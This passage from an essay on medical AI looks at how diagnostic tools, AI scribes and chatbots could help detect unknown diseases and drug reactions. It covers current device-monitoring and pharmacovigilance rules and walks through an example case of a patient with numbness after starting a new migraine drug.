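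For discovery, however, the doctor's disagreement only needs to be recorded. A hospital could treat the patient according to the AI's diagnosis, unless the doctor saw an immediate danger, and send the doctor's objection to the reviewer. This would keep the 200 good objections without causing the 980 extra errors, though the reviewer would have to find the good ones among all 1,180 objections. Doctors would still have to spend time recording their objections, and they may stop if doing so never changes what happens to the patient.

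The idea of a small corps of specialists also deserves more attention. The corps would resemble the named reviewer, but at a national level, and would cost much less than keeping a doctor on every case.

### What regulators make companies monitor

Rules in force in 2026 require makers of diagnostic AI that counts as a medical device to monitor it for harm. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that could have such results if they recurred. The EU's Medical Device Regulation goes further, requiring manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its life, and to report serious incidents and significant increases in lesser ones. Great Britain has had broadly similar rules since June 2025. The EU's AI Act adds monitoring duties for high-risk AI, but these don't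 apply to AI in medical devices before August 2027.

All of these rules could in principle cover a missed new disease, because a wrong diagnosis can contribute to a death. But someone would first have to realise that the diagnosis was wrong, which nobody can do while the disease is undiscovered. None of the rules specifically requires companies to test for unknown diseases or count the cases their tools can't explain.

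Reporting rules fit drug harms even less well. A company that makes diagnostic software has to report harm from the software, while the company licensed to sell a medicine is responsible for reporting harm from the medicine. If a tool labels a thousand drug reactions as infections, neither company necessarily learns of it. Under American law, some software that advises clinicians is also exempt from device regulation, provided that they can review the basis for its advice themselves. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, but a language model that explains its suggestions to doctors might.

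### Side effects described to a chatbot

Patients increasingly describe symptoms to a chatbot before or instead of seeing a doctor. If someone types that their hands have gone numb since they started a new medicine, they have described a suspected drug reaction, but probably nobody has a duty to report it.

Drug companies have a duty to report suspected drug harms. American vaccine manufacturers, for instance, must report adverse events they learn of, as *COVID-19 mRNA Vaccines Are Generally Safe in the Short Term* notes. In the EU and UK, companies must also check their websites and other digital services for suspected reactions, which would include a chatbot for their own product. But the company behind a general chatbot doesn't sell the drug and isn't a health professional, so no drug safety rule appears to oblige it to pass anything on, even if 50 people described the same reaction to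 its chatbot in the same month.

A patient's conversation with a chatbot often contains most of what a report needs. According to *Vigi4Eudra-score*, a spontaneous report in Europe must have at least an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. The chatbot could ask for anything missing, fill in the national form and let the patient decide whether to send it. This would respect privacy better than automatic reporting, and could reach people who don't know they can report. Patients sent only 9% of reports in 2014, and Costa and colleagues found that ignorance was the most common reason for not reporting.

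The main risk is that agencies will receive many poor reports. A chatbot that suggests a drug as the cause of every headache could unfairly damage a good medicine's reputation, as happened with Debendox. The patient, the doctor and the company might also each report the same reaction. The chatbot should let patients describe what happened before it names any drug, and it should mark the reports it helped to write so that agencies can analyse them separately.

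### The numb patches, from consultation to reply

The case of the woman taking the new migraine drug shows how these measures could work together. She tells her doctor that her hands have gone numb "in patches, like gloves with holes". Before opening the diagnostic tool, the doctor types "Trapped nerve? Patches odd." The tool suggests carpal tunnel syndrome. Underneath, it lists two details that this diagnosis doesn't explain: the patches cross the areas served by different nerves, and they began ten days after the first tablet. The doctor still thinks a trapped nerve is likely and orders a nerve test.

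The AI scribe drafts "hand numbness, likely carpal tunnel" and puts the woman's own sentence and the dates beside it. Because the drug is new and numbness isn't on its label, a report opens with her sentence and the dates filled in. The doctor ticks "not sure" and sends the report to the drug agency, with a copy to the hospital's reviewer, which takes about a minute.

The reviewer, a pharmacist, searches for patients on the same drug whose notes mention numbness, tingling or "carpal tunnel". She finds a man who described patches of numbness, but whose doctor recorded a trapped nerve in both hands. He had also described the patches to a chatbot, which offered him a report form that he never sent. The pharmacist rings him, learns that the numbness began in his second week on the drug, and asks his doctor to report it. She writes back to the first doctor about the second case and asks whether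 the woman's numbness fades if she stops the tablets.

The design could still fail at several points. The woman might not mention the tablets, the tool might classify numbness as common in people with migraine and list nothing, or the doctor might close the form. If the man's clinic had kept only the drafted note, the pharmacist would have seen another case of carpal tunnel syndrome and looked no further. If the nerve test shows that the woman has a trapped nerve after all, the pharmacist will tell the agency, and the false alarm will have taken a minute of the doctor's time.
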